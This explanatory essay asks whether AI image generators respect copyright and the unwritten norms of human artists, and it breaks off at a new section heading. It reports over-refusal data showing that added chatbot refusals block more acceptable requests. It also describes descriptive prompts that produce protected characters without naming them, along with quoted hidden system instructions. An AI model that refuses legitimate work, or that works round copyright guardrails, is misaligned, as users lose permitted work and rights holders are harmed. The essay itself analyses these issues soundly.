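# Whether image generators can respect copyright and the unstated norms of human artists

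## What a generator is asked to respect

Image generators are AI products that turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Developers train generators on huge collections of existing pictures, many of them under copyright, and the images they produce sometimes show characters, faces or logos that belong to someone. Human artists work under the same laws and under professional customs that clients rarely spell out. How far people can rely on generators to stay within the same limits is partly a technical question and partly one of law and custom.

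A small game studio might ask a freelance illustrator for "a plumber in a video game". The illustrator has almost certainly heard of Mario, the moustached plumber in a red cap who has starred in Nintendo's games since the 1980s, and knows not to submit him as original work. The studio gets a different plumber without having to mention Nintendo. An image generator given much the same words often draws Mario. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced him.

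### How a model learns and draws

An image generator draws using a model, a neural network that is in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets them. The weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. The developer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For an image model, the examples are pictures with captions. Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion models, told the Office that it had used a filtered set of two billion of them. The aim is for the weights to capture general patterns, such as what a cap looks like from the side, but a model can also become able to reproduce particular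 images or characters closely, which researchers call memorisation.

Many generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the network has to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise, predicts what to remove, removes some of it, and repeats. *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that the picture emerges over many such steps. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) used 50 steps per picture for the three freely downloadable models they tested. The prompt guides every step. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, a text encoder converts the words into a list of numbers, and layers inside the network relate those numbers to the half-finished image, so that the noise resolves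 into something that fits the description.

Autoregressive models generate an image piece by piece, more like the way a chatbot generates text. A tokenizer first converts pixels into tokens, which are symbols from a fixed set. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) likens these tokens to a visual language that the network must learn alongside ordinary text. In training, the network learns to predict each of a picture's tokens from the caption and the tokens before it. To generate an image, it predicts tokens from the user's prompt in the same way, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used diffusion, while the image generation that the company built into GPT-4o in March 2025 is autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context* (2026)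 presents a design that combines the two methods, in which an autoregressive network predicts the tokens and a diffusion decoder produces the final image from them.

The choice of method makes little obvious difference for the plumber. Both methods produce the picture from associations between words and images in the training data, and neither checks who owns the result.

### The model and the system around it

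Any such check has to come from further training or from the product built around the model. Users of a commercial generator do not deal with the model directly, as the U.S. Copyright Office points out. They use a system that includes the model and the filters, prompt rewriting and policies around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a September 2026 document on the product's risks and safeguards, describes one such system. Software checks a request against company policy before the image model receives it, and a separate monitoring model inspects the inputs and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

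The same model can behave differently in two systems. Avram Piltch's January 2024 Tom's Hardware article, *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, compared ChatGPT with Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, which both ran on DALL·E 3 at the time. When Piltch asked for Mickey Mouse by name, Bing drew him, while ChatGPT declined and offered an original character. When he typed "video game plumber", both drew Mario. ChatGPT's extra caution evidently came from the layers around the model, which reacted to the name. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may have no such layers. The three downloadable models that Hoag and colleagues tested in March 2026 did not refuse a single prompt.

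### The rights involved

Three bodies of law matter most for a picture of a plumber.

- Copyright protects expression, the particular form that an author gives a work, and leaves ideas free for everyone. A plumber who runs and jumps through a game is an idea. Mario's face, cap and overalls, in the combination Nintendo draws, are expression. Style falls on the free side of the line, so copyright does not stop anyone from working in another artist's manner as long as they do not copy the works themselves.
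- Trademark protects signs of origin, such as names and logos that tell buyers which company stands behind a product. The usual question is whether buyers would be confused. A plumber of wholly original design could still cause trouble with a real company's logo on the toolbox.
- Publicity rights in the United States, and personality rights in many other countries, protect a person's likeness: a recognisable face, body or voice. They would come into play if the plumber had a famous actor's face. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* series began with this subject, under the name "digital replicas", in July 2024.

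Characters are an awkward case for copyright because the protection is not tied to any one picture. A drawing of Mario in a pose that Nintendo never published can still infringe. This makes characters hard to police by technical means, as He and colleagues note, because software that looks for near-duplicates of training images will miss a familiar character in a new pose. Protection eventually expires. The earliest Mickey Mouse, from the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, entered the American public domain at the start of 2024, while later versions remained under copyright.

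Many American copyright disputes depend on substantial similarity, the test of whether one work takes too much of another's protected expression. Courts word the test differently, but they generally set aside what copyright doesn't protect, such as the bare idea of a plumber with a wrench, and ask whether the rest is so similar that an ordinary observer would think one work was taken from the other.

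Fair use permits some uses of a protected work without a licence, for example in criticism, parody or teaching. Courts judge each case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Neither doctrine depends only on whether people recognise the character. A parody of Mario, for example, could be fully recognisable and still lawful. Researchers nonetheless measure recognition because software can estimate it across thousands of images but cannot settle the legal question. It seems right, as He and colleagues argue, that a recognisable character makes a finding of infringement more likely in many jurisdictions. Hoag and colleagues warn that their detector's result is not a legal conclusion about similarity.

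### Stated and unstated norms

All of this law consists of stated norms, which are rules that somebody has written down for those who must follow them. Contract terms, a provider's usage policy and instructions to a machine are also stated norms. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a user's February 2024 report of the hidden instructions that ChatGPT apparently received for use with DALL·E. Those instructions prohibited the style of any artist whose latest work dated from after 1912, and required the system to turn a request for a copyrighted character into a description of a specific different character.

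An unstated norm is an expectation that members of a practice hold each other to without putting it in the request. The studio that asks for a drawing of a plumber expects to be able to publish it as its own, and expects that the illustrator did not sell the same drawing to a competitor last month. Unstated norms overlap with the law but can be looser or stricter. They are looser for fan art, which Piltch observes most rights holders leave alone when nobody profits from it, although they could sue. They are stricter for imitating a living artist's style, which copyright permits but many artists object to. OpenAI made this norm explicit in March 2025, when it added a refusal for requests to imitate living artists' styles and cited concerns in the creative community.

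The studio leaves much unsaid because no one can foresee every way a drawing might go wrong. It could prohibit Mario, Luigi, anyone else's characters, real logos, actors' faces and work recycled from an earlier job, but the list would never be finished. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete. They still work because courts read in terms that the parties never wrote, and both sides know from custom what a reasonable client would have meant. An illustrator who has internalised the relevant norms follows them by judgement, without an instruction or an outside check each time, and so fills most of the gaps before anyone notices them.

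Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have taken up this argument. A prompt is also an incomplete contract, and usually a very short one. Longer prompts help only to a point, for the same reason that longer contracts do. On this view, a machine needs something like a person's ability to interpret an instruction in light of the surrounding law and culture if it is to serve people well.

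OpenAI notes that generated images typically contain many details that the prompt does not specify. A plumber, for example, has to have a face and overalls of some colour. The illustrator chooses these details to avoid Nintendo's designs, whereas the model fills them in with what its training made likely, which for a plumber in a video game is very often Mario.

One weakness of the comparison with contracts is that a model has no fee or reputation to lose, though the company that runs it does. An illustrator who passes off Mario as original work, by contrast, may lose the fee and the client, and might face a lawsuit. So the argument explains what is missing from a prompt better than it explains how a model would come to supply it.

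### What "reliably" can mean

People who ask whether generators reliably respect these norms may have different things in mind:

- The generator never produces a protected subject that the user did not ask for. The test is a descriptive request, one that gives features but no name, like the one for the plumber.
- The generator refuses when the user does ask for a protected subject. The simplest test is a named request, such as "Mario fixing a sink".
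- The generator does either of these without blocking lawful work. Nintendo's own staff may draw Mario, and anyone may draw a plumber.

An image generator can meet one requirement and fail another. In Piltch's test, ChatGPT refused to draw Mickey Mouse when asked for him by name, but then drew Mario for a user who had not named any character. It did better with Peter Pan, correctly treating him as in the public domain and drawing him while avoiding Disney's version.

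Published measures follow these distinctions only in part. Hoag and colleagues report a refusal rate, the share of test prompts for which content checks stop the system from returning an image, and an occurrence rate, the share of all test prompts, including refused ones, that yield an image with a recognisable protected subject. A system that refused every prompt would therefore have an occurrence rate of zero, the best possible score. Their descriptive prompts also differ from the studio's request, because a language model wrote each one to capture the look of a particular character, celebrity or logo in up to 60 words or 50 keywords. The results are therefore less informative about users who have no particular subject in mind.

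A generator could avoid copying any character by producing images unrelated to the request, so Luxi He and colleagues use two scores. The first counts how many of 50 well-known characters a detector recognises in the output. The second estimates whether the image still shows the general thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse when the user asks for Mickey. A good safeguard lowers the count and keeps the second score high, so a request for Mario would still produce a plumber, but not one recognisable as Mario.

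Blocking more prohibited images can mean refusing more acceptable requests. In March 2025 OpenAI published figures for GPT-4o's image generation that cover all its content policies, including those on violence and sexual material, rather than copyright alone. On prompts from testers trying to defeat the safeguards, filters on prompts and images kept 95.5% of results within policy and let through 94.1% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the share within policy rose to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests let through fell to 85.6%. On prompts modelled on everyday use, the same change moved each figure by only 0.3 percentage points. Extra caution seems to block few plainly innocent requests but considerably more acceptable ones near the limit of what is allowed, and an innocent request for a video-game plumber is very near that limit.

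## Three answers to the question

People who agree that image generators draw Mario for users who never named him draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that nobody can rely on a generator to avoid copying. Others think that software around the model can prevent copying that the model alone would not. Midjourney, which makes one of the most popular generators, rejects the demand that generators avoid drawing such characters. In its view, whether a picture of a famous character infringes copyright depends on what the user does with it, and the user should be responsible for that use.

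### No: copies arrive without warning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, and Reid Southen, a concept artist for films, wrote the best-known case for distrust. Marcus and Southen, in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), got recognisable film and game characters from Midjourney and DALL·E 3 with prompts that named neither the character nor the film. They reason from there roughly as follows:

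1. A neural network breaks what it takes from training pictures into many tiny pieces, and nobody has a dependable way to trace an output back to its sources.
2. The system therefore cannot tell the user whether a figure is a stock type or someone's property, and it attaches no warning to any particular picture.
3. Users cannot make up for this, because they recognise only what they have already seen.
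4. Filters handle the cases that their makers foresee, and the supply of unforeseen cases may be endless.
5. So people cannot rely on generators to avoid infringement, and developers should train them only on work that they have licensed.

Marcus and Southen think older tools do not have this problem. A drawing program contains nobody else's pictures unless the user imports them, and an image search links to the source. A generator returns what looks like original artwork and does not show where it came from. A game studio that suspects a character was copied can at least ask a human illustrator which references they used.

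A user who gets an image of Mario can recognize and discard it, but Marcus and Southen point out that users may not recognize less famous work. In an example they take from a social media user, someone asks for a beautiful, sharp photo of an otter leaping out of the water and gets what is essentially a real photograph that a little-known wildlife photographer spent three weeks in the rain to take. They also cite a report of a person who asked for a man smoking in the style of the 1960s and used the result in a video, unaware that it nearly duplicated a Getty Images photo of Paul McCartney.

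A reader commenting on Marcus and Southen's article fairly objects that models tend to memorise pictures that recur in their training data, and an obscure photograph may occur only once. *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, by the legal scholar Matthew Sag (2026), draws on research that found this pattern in language models. Models may therefore be least likely to reproduce the works that users are least likely to recognise. If the second-hand account is accurate, the McCartney photo falls in between, common enough for a model to memorise but not familiar to everyone.

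Marcus and Southen also object that developers trained on people's work without consent. They treat copied characters as evidence of this, and they consider it wrong whatever the user ends up seeing, so a filter that kept every protected character out of the output would not meet their objection. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had told Forbes that the company did not seek consent from living artists, and that no registry exists for tracing a hundred million images to their owners. Open Future's *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024) singled out the remark as notable.

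### Yes, with safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the blog AI Snake Oil, replied to Marcus and Southen the same month. They argued that developers could easily fix the problem of similar outputs, according to the long extracts in Marcus's *No, multimodal ChatGPT is not going to “trivially” solve Generative AI's copyright problems* (2024). ChatGPT had recognised the characters in all nine Midjourney images they took from the article. If a general-purpose chatbot can do this, a developer can put a similar check between the model and the user and block any image it recognises.

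On this view, the model does not need to understand ownership, because the whole system can be reliable even when the model is not. OpenAI's checks on requests and finished pictures are based on the same idea.

Marcus was not persuaded. Southen spent about 45 minutes showing ChatGPT more Midjourney images, and it identified some, described others vaguely and got others wrong. It struggled with one of Southen's own artworks from the film *Jupiter Ascending*. Marcus also suspected that such a filter would flag some original pictures, and wondered whether Midjourney could afford to run it on every image. A short trial of an early 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about detection in late 2026. The underlying point is stronger, because software can match a picture only to something it has a record of, and there are many more records of famous characters than of otter photographs.

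Sag gives developers a legal reason to install even imperfect filters. He points to recent American rulings on AI training in which judges treated safeguards against infringing outputs as relevant to fair use. A developer whose system copies too often therefore puts its defence of the training at risk. As Sag reads the case law, courts consider whether the company could foresee the copying and took reasonable precautions, although developers often assume that users alone make the copies. The risk is greater with characters because even a recognisable sketch can infringe, which he calls the "Snoopy problem". He concludes that developers need, in practice, to filter both prompts and outputs.

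The standard here is managing the risk of copying, which is much looser than never copying. Sag also concedes that filters will block lawful expression. He expects licensing to reduce some of this blocking, as it did on YouTube, whose Content ID system finds rights holders' material in uploaded videos. Rights holders chose to earn money from more than 90% of the claims instead of blocking the videos, and have received over $12 billion in total. Sag sees early signs of the same pattern in the settlements between major record labels and the AI music companies Suno and Udio.

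Film studios accept that safeguards work and draw a harsher conclusion. In June 2025 two of them sued Midjourney, and Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) builds its accusation from a few steps:

- Midjourney already blocks prompts that ask for nudity or violence.
- Other AI services already refuse prompts for protected characters, or screen finished images for them.
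- Disney and Universal wrote to Midjourney asking for measures of this kind, and it went on to release a new version without them.
- So Midjourney could prevent the copying and has "affirmatively chosen not to".

Three months later, Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) called the lack of protection a "calculated and profit-driven decision". It also alleges that when Midjourney launched video generation, the service at first refused to animate many images of Warner Bros. characters. According to IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025), the studio says Midjourney then removed the block and announced an "improvement" that would mean "fewer blocked jobs".

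The comparison with nudity holds only in some cases. A nudity filter needs only the picture. A filter for Mario also needs a record of Mario, which is easy to provide. But a filter that blocked only *infringing* pictures of Mario would need information about who requested each picture, whether they had permission, and what they planned to do with it. The comparison therefore works well for famous characters whose owners want them blocked everywhere, badly for the otter, and not at all for a lawful parody.

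### The duty belongs to the user

In its August 2025 answer to the lawsuit, Midjourney (2025) admits that it uses technical measures against nudity and some violent content but has taken none specific to the studios' works. It does not deny that it could do more, but it denies that the law requires such measures.

The company argues that its platform is an instrument that makes images only at its users' direction. Users may have legitimate reasons to draw a famous character, such as non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, or social criticism. Whether a picture infringes depends partly on how someone uses it, and the company says it "cannot know" whether a picture infringes without notice from the copyright owner and information about the use. It concludes that the duty not to infringe falls on users, who accept it in the terms of service, and that owners who object should report specific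 images so that the company can take them down and the user can respond.

Human artists have much the same freedom in practice. An illustrator can fill a sketchbook with drawings of Mario and nobody will sue. A game studio's art director might pin one to the wall to show what a new character must not look like. Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, says in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". Users of image generators can likewise alter the output before they publish it. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* reports Midjourney's view that similarity to an existing work is not enough to prove infringement.

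In *AI Didn't Break Copyright Law*, Jason Willems (2026) gives another reason not to put the duty on the company. He argues that there is no clear line where an output becomes infringing, so enforcement relies on lists of banned phrases that users keep finding ways around. He asks whether a company that takes on the job would be liable for every gap in its filter.

American law has sometimes protected the makers of tools. In 1984 the Supreme Court cleared Sony of liability for its video recorder because the device had commercially significant lawful uses. In March 2026 it sided with the internet provider Cox in a case over customers' file-sharing. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the ruling. Midjourney has since cited it to try to narrow the studios' case. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s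 Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement.

The comparison to a sketchbook is weaker when millions of people use the same image generator. In a later version of his essay, Willems writes that copyright never defined exactly where infringement begins and worked by limiting scale and distribution, and that AI training removes those limits. Midjourney admits that it had nearly 21 million subscribers in September 2024, and says that images they make may appear in a searchable gallery on its site. Robert Rosenberg, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, rejects the idea that Midjourney merely hosts what users make. He says that "Midjourney created the work," whereas YouTube did not create the videos on its site.

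Placing the duty on users also assumes that they know when an image copies protected work. Someone who types "Mario fixing a sink" knows this, but someone who asks for an otter does not. Marcus and Southen quote the risk analyst Vicki Bier, who asks how a user can be responsible for infringing material they have never seen. An article in the National Law Review suggests that a user who gives general instructions is more like a client commissioning a picture than someone operating a copying machine, and may not control the result enough to be legally the infringer. That reasoning does not extend to prompts designed to extract a protected work. *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and argues that in most cases it will be hard to show that any person, whether a user or someone at the company, acted with the volition that direct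 infringement requires.

Midjourney's position is therefore strongest for named requests. For descriptive requests, which illustrators handle easily, it assigns the duty to the person with the least information.

### How far the answers fit together

Marcus and Southen insist on licensed training data "unless and until" someone can report sources accurately or filter out the vast majority of violations. Narayanan and Kapoor say developers can already build such a filter. This part of the dispute is about engineering, so good tests could change either side's mind, but the complaint about consent would remain.

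Sag and Marcus both expect or want more licensing, but the money would go to different people. Under a training licence, the developer pays everyone whose pictures it uses, while under a system like Content ID, payment goes to owners whose work the software recognises in the output. Nintendo could profit from either, but the otter photographer would probably be paid only under the training licence.

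The studios' argument partly overlaps with the case for distrust. *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney* describes their allegation that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, whom the user had not named. But the studios cannot accept the whole case, because if filters were as ineffective as Marcus suspects, Midjourney's failure to install them would hardly count as a choice. Dmytro Sizov reported in *Midjourney* (2026) that the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said they want the copying to stop but do not want to shut Midjourney down, a demand that makes sense only if a generator can run without copying.

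Midjourney and its critics also make claims that can both be true. Marcus and Southen say that a generator cannot identify where a form came from, and Midjourney says that it cannot know what will happen to a picture. An illustrator working on a commission usually knows a fair amount about both, which is a large part of why the client can leave so much unsaid.

A system could combine filtering with user responsibility. It might avoid drawing Mario for people who asked only for a plumber, since they presumably gain nothing from him, but still draw him for people who ask by name and accept the consequences. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks filters would bring Midjourney closer to Sony's lawful video recorder, but she thinks the company does not want them because users like recognisable characters. This compromise would not satisfy the studios, which want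 Midjourney to reject named requests too.

### Questions that evidence could settle

- How often do ordinary descriptive requests, from people with no particular character in mind, produce a recognisable protected subject? Marcus and Southen showed that it happens. Only a count over a large sample of real prompts would show how common it is.
- Do models reproduce obscure works, or mainly ones that recur in the training data? Researchers would need to compare outputs with training pictures that occur only once. The records for such a comparison exist: in September 2026 a judge approved a protocol for Midjourney to copy its training data into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).
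- How much does a filter catch beyond the most famous characters, and how many lawful pictures does it block? A test would have to include little-known photographs and original designs as well as Mario.
- Can a developer train a competitive generator on licensed pictures alone? Marcus and Southen accept that the results may be worse, and a comparison of finished models could show by how much.
- What do users do with pictures of protected characters? If most stay in private folders, the sketchbook is a reasonable comparison. If many end up in advertisements or on merchandise, it isn't.
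- Do human artists reliably know where their own forms come from? The case for distrust assumes that they do, or at least that they do much better than a machine. Studies of unintentional copying by people would bear on this.
- Who makes the copy in the eyes of the law, and does the answer change when the user never named the character? Courts will have to decide how much control or foresight is enough.
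- Can a picture infringe as soon as the system generates it, or does that depend on what the user does next? McCarthy and the studios give opposite answers, and a ruling on images that nobody published or sold would test them most directly.

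## What human artists actually internalise

Anyone who holds image generators to the standard of a human illustrator assumes that illustrators know which uses of other people's work their colleagues would object to, and that they notice when they are copying. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly in separate fields. Some have asked comedians, chefs, tattooists and fan artists about their unwritten rules, while psychologists have counted how often people repeat someone else's idea when trying to come up with their own. They have found that people know the rules of their own trade rather well but are considerably worse at noticing when they break them.

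### How comedians police each other

Copyright law plays almost no part in stand-up comedy. It formally covers jokes, but Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, found no infringement lawsuits between rival comedians. Most comedians can't afford to sue. Copyright also doesn't protect the idea behind a joke, so a thief can keep the idea and change the words, and the victim would have to prove that the other comedian did not think of the joke independently.

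Law professors Oliar and Sprigman held 19 long telephone interviews with working comedians, some better known than others. They picked half the comedians at random from a list on Comedy Central's website and found the rest through a MySpace group and personal contacts. They do not claim the sample is representative, but the comedians agreed on the main points, and their accounts matched what others in the business had written.

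The central rule is that nobody may perform another comedian's joke. It goes further than copyright in several ways:

- It covers ideas. One comedian explained that anyone may joke about a person having sex in a church, but if the joke adds a priest who catches them, the idea itself is off limits to others.
- If one comedian thinks of the premise and another thinks of the punchline, the first owns the whole joke. Copyright law would treat them as joint authors.
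- Ownership never ends, whereas copyright generally expires 70 years after the author's death.

Comedians often watch each other's acts, partly to catch thefts from themselves or their friends. A comedian who suspects a theft usually raises it privately first, explaining how the jokes are similar and how long they have been telling theirs. Most disputes end there, but if one doesn't, the aggrieved comedian may tell colleagues, ask clubs not to book the offender, or refuse to appear on the same bill. Booking agents, many of whom used to be comedians, may stop taking the offender's calls. Violence is rare. None of the interviewees had taken part in it or seen it, though a number expressed some approval.

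The interviews are less clear about how far comedians have internalised the rule. Interviewees called joke theft a taboo and said it was uncommon. When two comedians conclude that they thought of the same joke independently, one often drops it as a courtesy, which goes beyond what the rule requires. But Oliar and Sprigman also heard that theft is more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, so some comedians apparently follow the rule less closely where other comedians are less likely to be watching. Enforcement also tends to fail when the thief is more popular than the victim, because a club owner may prefer a full house and most of the audience doesn't care who wrote the jokes.

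Comedians also have to learn the rule against copying jokes. It had little force in the vaudeville era, when performers freely reused stock jokes, and became effective only from the early 1960s. *The Comedy Bible*, a popular guide for beginners, now lists it first among its ten commandments. Professionals can leave a norm unstated because each of them has already been told it. Some details may have changed since the interviews, because social media has altered the setting in which comedians work, as Hannah Pham notes in *Standing Up for Stand-Up*.

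### Chefs, tattooists and fans

French chefs have similar customs, although copyright gives recipes little protection. For *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, Fauchart and von Hippel sent a questionnaire to chefs recognised by the Michelin Guide and interviewed ten in person. The writer David Bollier reports 104 responses from 485 chefs, while *Fauchart and Hippel (2006)*, an entry in the online catalogue Copyright Evidence, gives 94. Either figure is about a fifth of the chefs asked, and those who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

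Fauchart and von Hippel identified three norms among chefs. A chef must not copy a colleague's innovative recipe exactly, must ask permission before passing on a secret a colleague has shared, and must credit the colleague who developed an important recipe. Chefs who break these norms lose standing, and other chefs become less willing to answer their questions. The second penalty is serious because chefs learn a great deal from each other.

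Copyright probably protects tattoo designs, but tattooists choose not to rely on it. Lawsuits are rare, according to Written Description's *Perzanowski on Tattoo IP Norms* (2012). In a dispute over the boxer Mike Tyson's face tattoo, a leading copyright scholar argued that copyright does not cover tattoos, and the judge apparently called the argument "silly".

For *Tattoos and IP Norms* (2013), the legal scholar Aaron Perzanowski interviewed 14 American tattooists in person, by Copyright Evidence's count. He found them by snowball sampling, in which each contact leads to others, so they may have agreed with each other more than tattooists in general do. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, tattooists are not supposed to copy a custom tattoo, which a colleague designed with a particular client, but may freely reuse "flash", the books of standard designs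 that tattooists make for that purpose.

Tattooists enforce these norms informally, partly out of respect for one another and partly because copying would damage the market for custom tattoos, on which many of them depend. Clients who pay for a custom tattoo expect it to be theirs alone. Perzanowski adds that the norms make it harder for newcomers to enter a crowded trade, much as a guild's rules would. Tattooists also accept that clients control their own bodies. Perzanowski (2023) argues in *Tattoos, Norms, and Implied Licenses* that both sides take the necessary permissions for granted as part of the bargain, and warns that a few recent copyright lawsuits could disrupt that understanding. The game studio that commissions a plumber character and expects to be free to publish it relies on a similar unwritten term.

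Fan creators write stories and draw pictures about characters that other people own. *Understanding Copyright Law in Online Creative Communities* (Fiesler, Feuston and Bruckman, 2015) analysed public forum posts from eight online communities for music, video, art and writing. Copyright was a frequent subject, often because it had caused somebody a problem. Fiesler and Bruckman later interviewed 15 people from Tumblr and LiveJournal about their communities' unwritten rules, according to Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Bruckman (2019)*.

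Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler (2018)* summarises the findings: fans regard credit as essential and asking permission as good manners, and they frown on making money. A fan who breaks these rules may have the work publicly labelled "art theft". Some fans interpret the rule about money very strictly. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, mentions a participant who objected even to banner ads on a website that hosts remixed work.

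Fiesler writes in *Everything I Needed to Know* (2018) that by 2007 she had taken part in fan fiction for a decade. That experience probably helped her get candid answers, though an outsider might have asked more about fans who ignore the rules.

### Stricter and looser than copyright

These communities often object to copying that the law allows. American law generally doesn't require people to credit the artist when they use a public-domain drawing, but chefs and fans treat missing credit as an offence in itself. Comedians object to anyone performing someone else's material, even with credit. Many illustrators would think it dishonest to trace a figure from a photograph and present it as their own drawing, even if the pose is too general for copyright to protect or the photograph's owner has licensed it for any use.

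Custom also permits some things that the law might not. One example is fan art, and many fans do not much care whether the original author approves. Teachers encourage art students to learn by copying other people's drawings. A student's careful copy of a recent comic-book page is legally a reproduction, but few people would object unless the student sold it or claimed to have invented it. Artists who make an homage go further and borrow in public, expecting viewers to recognise the source. American copyright law has no separate exception for homage, so an artist who was sued would have to rely on fair use or argue that the works are not similar enough to infringe.

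Artists can find the same drawing acceptable or disgraceful depending on what its maker tells people about it. Courts mainly compare the new work with the original, but other artists also want to know whether the maker was open about the source and whether the copying took work away from anyone.

The communities also disagree with each other. Fans welcome a new version of an existing story, while comedians have little respect for even a skilful reworking of someone else's idea. A single tattooist follows one rule for custom work and another for flash. Fans who carefully credit each other may still be wrong about fair use, because they tend to reason from what seems fair to them. A company can also turn such customs into stated norms. Yin Harn Lee describes how parts of the video game industry have built fan communities' norms into their business models.

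An illustrator can therefore follow colleagues' norms and still infringe copyright, or stay within the law and lose their respect. Artists also do not all share the same unstated norms.

### Copying without knowing it

Knowing a rule is of limited use to people who don't realise they are breaking it. When a forgotten memory returns and seems like a new idea, psychologists call it cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism.

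Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the classic experiments in 1989. The Huffington Post's *The Biggest Reason We Steal Other People's Ideas* describes the basic design. People sat in groups of four and took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, until each person had given four examples in every category. Afterwards they had to write down the 16 examples they had given and think of new ones that nobody in the group had mentioned.

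Participants plagiarised other people's answers about 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the task. The Marginalian (2014), quoting a 1994 book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, reports that 75% of participants did so at least once when recalling their own examples and 70% when producing new ones. These figures are consistent, since with an error rate of 8% per answer, about three in four people would plagiarise at least once in 16 answers if errors fell at random. Participants plagiarised more in writing than in speech.

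This design required participants to supply a fixed number of answers, so people who ran out of memories may have written down examples they suspected were not theirs. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, had people generate ideas in pairs and then let them recall as many or as few as they liked. The errors persisted, but people listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own. This counts against the suspicion that greed explains unconscious plagiarism. Instead, people seem to be bad at remembering who said what. Gingerich and Sullivan, in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, similarly favour an explanation based on source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from.

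Many later experiments have found the same effect, some at higher rates. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, and recorded substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark asked people to improve ideas from an earlier session. A week later, participants were twice as likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own if they had worked on improving it. An illustrator who spends days reworking a reference picture might make the same mistake.

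*The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) reports an experiment closer to creative work. Small groups suggested ways to improve their university and to reduce traffic accidents. A week later each person had to offer four new ideas on each topic, and about 20% of these "new" ideas came from the first session. Participants then saw a mixed list of old and new ideas and had to say who had suggested each one. In this task they plagiarised at most a few per cent of the time, and in some cases less than 1%. They had much of the information they needed to avoid copying but did not use it while coming up with ideas.

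People also have trouble avoiding copying examples when they draw. In one series of experiments, participants had to invent creatures for a distant planet. Some first saw three example drawings, all with four legs, antennae and a tail, and were explicitly told not to copy any of their features. These features still appeared much more often in their drawings than in those of people who had seen no examples. Marsh and colleagues found the same pattern with invented words, even among people who could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

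An illustrator who has seen Mario hundreds of times is in a fairly similar position when trying to draw a different plumber. The comparison is limited because the researchers counted general features such as tails, and copying a tail is very different from copying a character.

Familiarity probably matters too. A group led by Patricia Tenpenny found no unconscious plagiarism when the material was unfamiliar made-up words, but Marsh and colleagues found an influence when several made-up words shared a pattern, such as the same ending. If this holds outside the laboratory, people are most likely to reproduce what they have seen many times, rather like image models.

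None of these tasks is much like a commission. The Psychologist quotes one group of researchers who concede that people rarely take turns producing answers knowing that a memory test will follow, and that their participants may not have cared whose idea was whose. A professional has more at stake, although Hollins and colleagues note that unconscious plagiarism occurs even when experimenters reward people for avoiding it. The percentages don't reliably indicate how often illustrators accidentally copy a character, and they shouldn't be compared with the occurrence rates that researchers measure for image generators.

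Working artists do sometimes mistake other people's material for their own. A few of the comedians Oliar and Sprigman interviewed admitted they had believed a joke was theirs until someone confronted them. Robin Williams told *Playboy* in 1992 that he had spent long nights improvising in comedy clubs and had accidentally repeated on talk shows some of the lines he heard there. He said he had stopped going to the clubs because he was tired of the looks other comedians gave him.

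### George Harrison's mistake

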